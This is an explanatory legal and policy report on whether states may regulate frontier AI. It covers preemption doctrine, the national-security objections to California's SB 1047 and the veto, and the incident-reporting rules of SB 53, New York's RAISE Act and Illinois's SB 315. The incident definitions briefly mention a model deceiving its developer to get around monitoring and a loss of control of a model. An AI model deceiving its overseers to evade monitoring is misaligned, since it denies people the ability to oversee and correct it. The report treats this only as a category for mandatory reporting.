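# Is frontier AI a national-security matter that states should not regulate?

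## What states and Washington each control in AI and security

In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate companies that build artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of the most capable systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no comparable statute. Critics of the state laws argue that states should leave regulation of these systems to Washington because the systems affect military competition, espionage and export policy. The argument became prominent in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. How much state regulation the argument rules out depends on what the systems can do and how the Constitution divides authority over them.

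### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. State laws need a more precise definition, so they usually rely on training compute and count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A data centre that sustained 10^19 operations a second would reach that total in a little under four months. Training compute is only a stand-in for capability. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, report the complaint that a fixed threshold could cover routine models and miss smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. State laws usually also consider company size, placing the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

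Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes them as parameters that scale the signals between a network's artificial neurons, turning an input into an output step by step. The weights are stored as computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, where the developer can neither monitor it nor take the copy back, and can often train away the refusals the developer built in.

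Governments treat frontier AI models as security matters chiefly because they may contribute to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. The concern about cyberattacks is already concrete. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers patch them or intruders exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that release led the White House, which otherwise favored deregulation, to explore government review of such models before they reach the public, though the order it issued in June made the scheme voluntary. The concern about biological and chemical weapons is that a model that answers questions as an experienced virologist or chemist would could help people past steps that used to require specialists.

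State legislators worry about the same risks. Every American state bill that CSIS compared covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the current ones define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The subject therefore does not divide neatly between state and federal government. California has a public-safety emergency if an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital network in Fresno. If a foreign intelligence service launched it, the same attack is also a national-security problem for Washington.

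### Two sources of authority

A state acts under its police power, its general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people, as when it inspects restaurant kitchens. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) traces this authority to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. A state legislature therefore needs no special grant of power to require AI developers to write safety plans, as long as neither the Constitution nor valid federal law bars it from doing so.

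The federal government has no general police power, only the powers the Constitution lists. Congress can declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and no state can commission a submarine fleet to face a foreign rival. The President makes treaties with the Senate's consent, so only Washington can sign a defence pact with Japan. Congress also regulates foreign commerce, so it sets the tariff on an imported car. Article I, Section 10 bars states from making treaties at all. Without Congress's consent, they may not keep troops in peacetime or go to war unless an enemy invades.

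"National security" is not on that list. The phrase covers several federal powers, and anyone who says it excludes the states has to name the specific power, or a statute passed under it, that does so. A foreign connection alone is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) notes that states run offices abroad, have imposed sanctions on Russia and sign pacts with foreign governments on subjects as sensitive as border security. In 2020 a federal district court rejected a challenge to California's carbon-trading agreement with Quebec under the Constitution's Compact Clause.

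Two constitutional limits can still block state laws where Congress has passed no conflicting law. First, courts read the commerce power as implicitly barring states from discriminating against interstate or foreign commerce or burdening it excessively. A state could not, for instance, charge a higher inspection fee on imported toys than on local ones. Judges look more closely at state laws that affect foreign commerce, where the country may need to speak "with one voice". The second limit is foreign affairs preemption, which displaces state laws that intrude on the federal conduct of foreign relations. Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations*, an annotated text of the Constitution, describes its scope as undefined where no federal policy exists.

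### How federal law displaces state law

Most disputes are about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out the kinds of preemption that courts recognise. For every kind, judges look for what Congress intended, starting with the statute's text.

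Express preemption rests on an explicit clause. Congress has barred states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, so a state cannot cap the fare from Denver to Chicago. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects state laws, or choose floor preemption, under which a federal rule displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. The federal minimum wage is a floor of this kind, since a state may require more. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants floor preemption for AI, but the bill has not passed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. For now, opponents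 of the state frontier laws have no general AI preemption clause to invoke.

Field preemption goes further, because it displaces even state laws that agree with federal ones. It applies where Congress has reserved a whole subject for federal regulation. A state cannot, for example, write its own design rules for locomotive brakes. Courts infer that Congress intended this when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, or when the federal interest is so dominant that it precludes state law on the subject.

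The dominant-interest test seems to suit a national-security argument. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state and carry a card, partly because the subject was so closely tied to federal responsibilities. But the Court has been reluctant to find that federal law occupies an entire field, and it has kept several such fields narrow. Detailed federal regulation does not prove that Congress meant to exclude the states. Even in nuclear safety, a recognised federal field, federal law does not displace every state law that affects the subject. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court let a whistleblower at a nuclear laboratory keep her state-law claim because its effect on the plant's safety decisions was not "direct and substantial".

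One line of cases is less favorable to the states. Congressional Research Service lawyers observe that, in some settings, a generally applicable law survives preemption more easily than one aimed at a field federal law occupies. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines because antitrust law applied to all businesses. Frontier AI statutes apply specifically to frontier developers, so that reasoning would do little to protect them if a court ever found that federal law occupied the field of frontier AI safety.

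Under conflict preemption, federal law can override a conflicting state law even if it does not occupy the whole field. The conflict can take two forms. The first is impossibility, where a company cannot obey both laws. The Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 per cent oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8 per cent. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal law required makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label, while injured patients argued that state law required a stronger warning. The Court held that the makers could not comply with both, even though they could have asked the federal regulator for help in changing the label. Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, it held that a state claim was preempted even though the maker could have avoided the conflict by no longer selling the drug. The same reasoning applies to security.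 If a state demanded a technical file that a developer could hand over only with a federal licence, the developer would have a serious impossibility argument against that demand, but not against the rest of the state law.

Under the obstacle form of preemption, a company could obey both laws, but the state law would obstruct a federal purpose. A federal rule once let carmakers choose among several restraint systems so that airbags would be introduced gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a state-law suit over a car that lacked a driver's airbag, because such suits would have taken that choice away. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), however, it allowed a suit over a rear seatbelt because the choice federal rules gave carmakers in that case served no significant federal objective. Some justices want to narrow the obstacle doctrine further. Justice Clarence Thomas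 rejects it outright, and in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, objected to implied preemption based on abstract purposes. A general appeal to American leadership in AI would be a weak argument for preemption before those three justices.

Courts often start from a presumption against preemption. When a state uses its historic police powers, judges assume that Congress did not override state law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient could therefore sue a drug maker under state law over an inadequate warning label, even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century.

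The Court applies this presumption unevenly. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, it declined to apply the presumption because of the long federal presence in maritime commerce. In *Wyeth*, it seemed to retreat from that position, and Congressional Research Service lawyers consider the matter unclear. For frontier AI, the two cases support different conclusions. A duty to publish a safety plan looks like ordinary state safety regulation in an area with little federal history. A state rule on who may receive model weights abroad would regulate an area that Washington has long controlled.

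An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, not a statute. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally cannot preempt state law alone, and that Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, did not purport to. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that a federal lawsuit against a state AI law must rest on a statute or a constitutional provision. By analogy, a president who dislikes Ohio's speed limits can tell the Justice Department to look for grounds to sue, but the limits still apply to Ohio's drivers. A valid federal regulation can preempt state law when an agency issues it under power that Congress has granted, so an export restriction backed by a statute differs legally from a White House policy statement.

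### The agencies involved

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls on commercial technology. These rules require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information reach foreign countries or persons. They also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for specified exports without a general rule.

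The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models when their developers agree to it; CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as participants. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Much of its work involves classified information, which only people with a clearance and a need to know may see. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private operators of power grids, hospitals and similar systems defend themselves.

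The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. It now also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which state law requires AI developers to disclose. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks and insurers, enforces cybersecurity rules against them, and houses the office that oversees New York's frontier AI law. Neither agency is an intelligence agency, but that does not settle whether either can do the job its legislature gave it.

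### Three questions inside one claim

The argument that states should not regulate AI because it is a national-security matter contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

Whether a state may act is a legal question that has to be answered separately for each duty it imposes. The answer depends on whether a federal statute, a valid regulation or a constitutional limit reaches that duty, not on how important the subject is. For example, a requirement to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, may be lawful even though a demand for export-controlled data is not.

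A state may have the right to regulate AI and still lack the engineers, clearances or secure facilities to do it well. Supporters of broad preemption make a general version of this point when they cite the expertise of federal agencies. Even politicians who defend state laws sometimes concede part of it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom Keith quotes, opposes preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington. Yet his own bill, which he withdrew and plans to bring back, would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The difficulty depends heavily on the task. Checking that a company has published a plan and followed it is far easier than testing whether a model can help build a weapon, and a state that does only the former may not need CAISI's resources.

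Even a competent state regulator could harm national security if its disclosures showed an adversary where a developer's defences are weak, or if its demands slowed American companies competing with Chinese rivals. State laws can also improve security. A duty to guard model weights makes them harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal, and CSIS argues that Congress could build on the states' experiments and reduce the security risks of AI misuse. Assessing a law's effect requires evidence of what it makes public, who receives the information it keeps confidential, and what delays or leaks have followed. Proof of harm would give Congress a strong reason to preempt the law, but until Congress acted, a court would still need a legal ground to set it aside.

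## The national-security objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By late August the bill was close to its final votes, and AI companies, trade associations and members of Congress had written to California officials to try to stop it. Several of them argued that the subject was a matter for the federal government. Their letters often mix doubts about California's authority and competence with concerns about the harm its law might do. The strength of each objection depends on what the bill would have required state officials to do.

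### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as both houses passed it at the end of August, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A harm counted only if a model caused or materially enabled it, and not if the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

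Under the bill, developers would do most of the security work. Before training a covered model, a company would have to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests for these harms, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It would also have to protect the model against sophisticated intruders and be able to shut it down fully, stopping the training run and every copy the company controlled. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

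Under the bill, state officials would mainly have received documents and enforced the rules. The bill required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026, it also required them to hire a private auditor every year. The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation.

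The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One seat was for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board had to approve regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, including yearly updates to the computing threshold. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) stressed that developers would not need a licence or advance clearance from any government body.

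Earlier versions of the bill went further. In mid-August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee adopted amendments that Anthropic and other technology companies had suggested. According to the news site TechYes, the amendments replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones. Silicon Republic, in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), reported that they also removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. However, the final text still allowed penalties for a violation that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety", and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. A version that a California State Assembly committee had worked on also included a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under the board, but the final act kept only the board.

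SB 1047 made some allowance for federal work. It required developers to consider guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, and let them redact confidential information that federal law protected. Where the bill's duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, the contract prevailed. A company that built a version of its model for the Defense Department could therefore follow the department's terms for that version, but would still owe California the full set of duties for the version it sold to the public. Under section 22609, the act did not apply where federal law preempted it.

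### OpenAI's arguments

OpenAI (2024) stated the national-security objection most fully, in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that frontier models matter so much to national security and competitiveness that the federal government should write and carry out the rules for them. It cited no statute or constitutional provision that barred California from acting. It gave practical reasons, each of which can support a federal law without ruling out a state one.

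The objection rested partly on expertise. OpenAI wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are "best managed by the federal government", and named the White House science office, the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. Few people would dispute that the Defense Department knows more about nerve agents than California's Attorney General does.

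Federal agencies' greater expertise does not preempt state law. Congress would have had to give those agencies sole authority over model safety, and OpenAI cited no act that did so. California's lack of expertise would be a practical obstacle only if the state needed that expertise for its own tasks and could not hire or borrow it. SB 1047 assigned the weapons tests to developers and the compliance checks to private auditors, and a lawyer needs no training in virology to tell whether a company reported a theft within 72 hours.

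OpenAI's point about expertise is a fair criticism of the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", though a weak criticism of the duties to write, publish and report. To enforce the ban, the Attorney General might have had to persuade a judge that a company had misjudged how much its model would help someone grow a pathogen. Some of the best evidence on that question could be classified, and a single weapons expert on the board would not have made up for the lack of it.

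OpenAI warned that states would "compete with the federal government for scarce talent and resources" and so dilute the expertise agencies had. It did not estimate how many specialists California would take. The bill would have created nine board seats, at least two of them for academics and one for a member of the AI industry, and the agencies involved would have needed staff. This objection would rule out a state law on practical grounds only if qualified people were so scarce that California's hiring left a federal agency unable to do its job, and if the people California hired would otherwise have worked for the federal government.

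The law would be valid even if it led California to hire experts whom the federal government wanted. California's police departments hire detectives whom the FBI would like to have, and that isn't treated as grounds for preemption. The worry about competition for experts would be stronger if twenty states each set out to build a laboratory for testing models against biological threats, but SB 1047 did not direct California to build one. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter from two technology trade associations, also argued that the federal AI Safety Institute could assemble experts and computing power without drawing on state budgets.

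**Export controls and open weights.** OpenAI came closest to a legal argument when it wrote about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It said the choice between open and closed models involves trade-offs that "intersect with issues like investment rules and export controls". Open weights do bear on export controls, because a foreign army can download them once a company posts them on a public website.

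SB 1047 contained no rule about foreign recipients, but it would have affected the same decision about whether to publish a model's weights, because it would have barred developers from publishing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Federal export policy would have displaced that ban only if Congress had reserved the regulation of publishing weights to the federal government, or if a valid federal rule had protected a developer's freedom to publish, as the airbag rule in *Geier* protected the carmakers' choice.

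OpenAI identified neither. The closest thing to a federal position appears in a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She cited a July report by a Commerce Department agency, which gave the government nonbinding advice to monitor open weights rather than restrict them for the time being. Had there been a federal export ban, it would have favored the same conduct as the state rule, since a company could have obeyed both by not releasing its weights. If a court had found a conflict, section 22609 would have disapplied the act only to the extent of that conflict, leaving the duty to report incidents in force.

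OpenAI argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries such as China. This counts against a state law only if the law would slow American developers noticeably more than a federal one would, and if a federal framework exists or is likely. By OpenAI's own account, in August 2024 the federal government had an executive order, voluntary commitments from companies, and bills to support the AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education. None of the measures it described would have required a developer to test a model for catastrophic risk, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

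An effect on competitiveness is not enough to displace a state law, because so many state laws have one. California's taxes and zoning rules, for example, also make it more expensive to run an AI company there. Moving to Texas would not have exempted a developer from SB 1047 because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to any company that did business in California. On that reading, a Chinese developer that sold its models to Californians would have had the same duties as OpenAI, but one that served only the Chinese military would not have.

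SIIA and CTA described the danger more specifically. They said the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" by restricting work on safety tools and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and by sending users to less safe foreign models. Evidence could support these predictions, but the two associations offered none in their letter.

OpenAI did suggest that states legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and that they help to build data centres and power plants. The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of its letter, because a shortage of electricity would slow American developers in a race with China at least as surely as a safety protocol would. So even on OpenAI's own view, importance to national competition cannot be what takes a subject away from the states. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said are "primarily regulated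 by the federal government". That is accurate, but "primarily" leaves room for state laws, and California had already passed its own on data privacy and net neutrality, as Wiener reminded his critics.

### What members of Congress and the Chamber wrote

OpenAI cited Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, as an ally, but she made a different case in her letter to Wiener of 7 August. She thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties, saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and feared that developers would stop publishing open models. She also objected that a "kill switch" would scare off entrepreneurs who built products on someone else's model. She did not say that California lacked authority or that the subject was federal. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside "for further study and consideration", which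 suggests she accepted that it had a role in the field.

On 15 August eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. The passages of their letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) repeat the complaint about immature science and add that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, did not sign the letter but issued her own statement the next day.

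Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, described Congress's work on AI at some length and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She also wrote that she wanted California to lead in AI in a way that protects consumers. She later told the broadcaster KQED that the state "has the responsibility to do the right thing". She objected to this bill but did not deny that the state could pass a better one.

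Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo (2024) made the clearest argument for federal control in a letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. They wrote that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act, against federal preemption. But they argued that sometimes "the federal interest is substantial" and state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts", and that SB 1047 was such a case. They said that America's lead over China was not guaranteed and that only the federal government could negotiate international rules for AI.

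"Should defer" is advice from one legislature to another, which California was free to decline, and the two members did not claim that any law compelled it to accept. Their examples also count against a general rule of deference. Air pollution crosses borders and is the subject of international negotiation, yet they had fought to keep California's power to regulate it. The federal power to negotiate agreements on AI would block a state law only if that law contradicted an agreement. Wiener had already argued that his bill required much the same testing that developers had promised at an international summit in Seoul.

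Lofgren and Eshoo had a better practical point. If California stopped a company from publishing a dangerous model, a developer in another state could publish one, and Californians could download it. A bill that reached every company doing business in California would have covered most developers able to spend $100 million on a training run, but not all. A federal law would have fewer such gaps, though Americans could still download a model published abroad. For weapons of mass destruction, the two members preferred federal rules on the physical equipment needed to make them. Such rules could operate alongside duties on AI developers, and the members did not explain in their letter why the country would have to choose. They also praised parts of the bill, including two duties that the state would have imposed on frontier developers: whistleblower protection and the public reporting added by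 the August amendments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Newsom on 22 August. It called the bill's requirements "premature", said they "would duplicate the federal efforts", and warned of a patchwork of rules that would deter small companies from using open models. It made no national-security argument. Its objection to duplication was about cost, and assumed that both the state and federal governments can regulate. That objection was also hard to reconcile with federal law, since the Chamber cited no federal duty that the bill would have repeated.

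### Wiener's reply

Wiener first answered the objection in a reply to Lofgren on 11 August, arguing that national security was a reason to pass the bill. He cited the risks of new pathogens and of cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with the same risks. He also corrected her on the "kill switch". As the final text confirms, a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the model was in its possession.

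Senator Scott Wiener conceded to OpenAI that "ideally Congress would handle this," according to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). But Congress had not acted, and he doubted that it would. He said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi likewise argued on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, that members of Congress who wanted a single federal rule could write one and preempt the states.

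Wiener and OpenAI agreed that federal regulation would be best, but disagreed about whether California should act before Congress did. The national-security objection does not settle that disagreement, because a danger grave enough to need federal attention is also a reason for a state to act while that attention is lacking, unless state action would make things worse.

Wiener also claimed that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which is a slight overstatement. OpenAI identified the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's role and the board as provisions with security implications, and objected to leaving them with state agencies. He was right that OpenAI did not call safety testing or a shutdown capability unreasonable in the letter.

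Wiener answered the claim that the bill endangered the country by naming two supporters with defence backgrounds. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called SB 1047 a "balanced legislative proposal". He said that it carried on from Biden's executive order and addressed "at the state level" the most dangerous near-term risks to civil society and national security. The other supporter was Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Defense Programs, perhaps the post most directly concerned with the weapons that the bill covered.

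The two retired officials' support matters because OpenAI had argued that people with national-security expertise should be in charge of these risks, and these two saw no danger in a state law and some benefit. Shanahan also described the bill as a continuation of federal policy, which runs against the idea that state and federal action exclude each other. However, the two do not speak for the Pentagon, and their endorsement is not an analysis of whether California's Attorney General could judge a model's biological risks.

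### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but in his message to the state senate he rejected the argument that California "does not have a role" in regulating what the technology could mean for national security (Newsom 2024). He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence and science.

He vetoed the bill for other reasons. It covered models based on their cost and computing power, but he thought that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. If anything, his complaint about small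 models supports a broader state law, the opposite of what OpenAI had asked for.

Newsom's veto message contains a little of the argument from expertise. He cited the guidance on national-security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing as an example of the evidence policymakers needed. But he treated this federal knowledge as something for a state law to draw on, and in the same passage he cited the work of California's own agencies, which were studying how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure.

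Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give publicly. Roll Call observed that he acted at the urging of critics who included members of Congress, and some of those critics had argued for federal control. But Newsom explicitly rejected that argument when he could have used it to justify the veto. Lofgren welcomed the veto anyway, and in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue "should be handled at the federal level", which she had not said in her first letter to Wiener.

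In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback but welcomed the governor's agreement that California had a role to play. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced SB 53, the successor law, which turned developers' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties.

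## How the California, New York and Illinois laws handle security-sensitive information

California's SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the provision state officials were least equipped to enforce. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) borrow much of SB 53's wording and take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Their requirements mainly concern information, so the security objection to them depends on what a developer has to reveal, who receives it and what the developer may withhold.

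### What developers publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for treating a capability as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

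A developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A summary need not contain the test questions or a laboratory protocol. A company could write that biologists had compared novices working with and without the model, and that the model's help fell below the company's threshold. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that many companies already issue with a new model.

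New York and Illinois require almost the same documents as California. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. Its framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

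### What they report in confidence

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries may be more sensitive than anything on the website, since they can describe models that no outsider has used. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but later amendments switched to confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

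The other confidential document is the critical safety incident report, which all frontier developers must file, whatever their revenue. The three laws define these incidents almost identically. They include theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, when any of these leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

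| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in DFS | The state emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
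| Who receives internal-use summaries | Cal OES | The DFS office | The emergency agency |
| Security redactions in published documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State may share incident reports with federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal rule can stand in for the state's | For incident reporting | For incident reporting, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rule requires audits |
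| Carve-out for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's sponsors say the shorter deadline improves on California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also stresses that a reasonable belief is enough to require a report, so a company cannot wait to finish its investigation. Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the act as another unique state standard, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard.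 That is about right for published documents, since one framework can satisfy all three states, but incident reports are less uniform, and each one has to go to several offices.

### The clauses that answer the security objection

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The New York and Illinois laws have the same clause. If export rules barred a company from publishing part of its framework, it could leave that part out without breaking any of the three laws.

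The clause covers only what a company publishes, and none of the laws gives a developer the same right to redact a confidential incident report. This may matter little in practice because the report is short. California's form requires a developer to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally.

Public-records laws ordinarily let a journalist, or a foreign embassy working through an intermediary, request a state agency's files. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports by employees because, the legislature said, their release could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, but each cites a wrong section number. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)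 Act* exempts internal-use assessments under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts employee reports under section 30, although its whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read both exemptions as the drafters intended, but a requester could argue that they don't cover these documents.

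Exempting a document from public disclosure does not protect it from theft. California and Illinois therefore require their agencies to take "all necessary precautions" to limit reports about internal use to staff who need to know, and New York requires reasonable precautions. None of the three laws requires a security clearance for access. Incident reports about models already on sale may be just as sensitive, but the access rules do not expressly cover them.

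None of the three laws requires the state to tell the federal government anything. In California, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the federal government, but SB 53 would not require Cal OES to inform the FBI even if it received a report of an attempted nerve-agent attack. Before they send a report to anyone, they must "strongly consider" the risks to national security. Illinois has the same rule for incident reports. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and it "may consider" the security risks but does not have to.

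California's law can let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and following it counts as complying with the state's. Suppose the Commerce Department issued voluntary guidance that developers should report dangerous incidents to CAISI within five days. Cal OES could designate that guidance, since five days is stricter than California's fifteen, and a company that opted in would report to CAISI instead of California. If the company then missed the five-day deadline, it would violate California law, even though the federal guidance was voluntary.

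That guidance would probably not qualify in New York, because its five-day deadline is longer than the state's 72 hours. A faster federal rule could qualify, but developers would have to send their reports to the state and federal authorities at the same time. Illinois has the strictest test, since the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits. It also offers companies the largest benefit, because those that meet the federal rule count as complying with the entire act. Illinois must designate any rule that qualifies, whereas the other two states may decline to do so.

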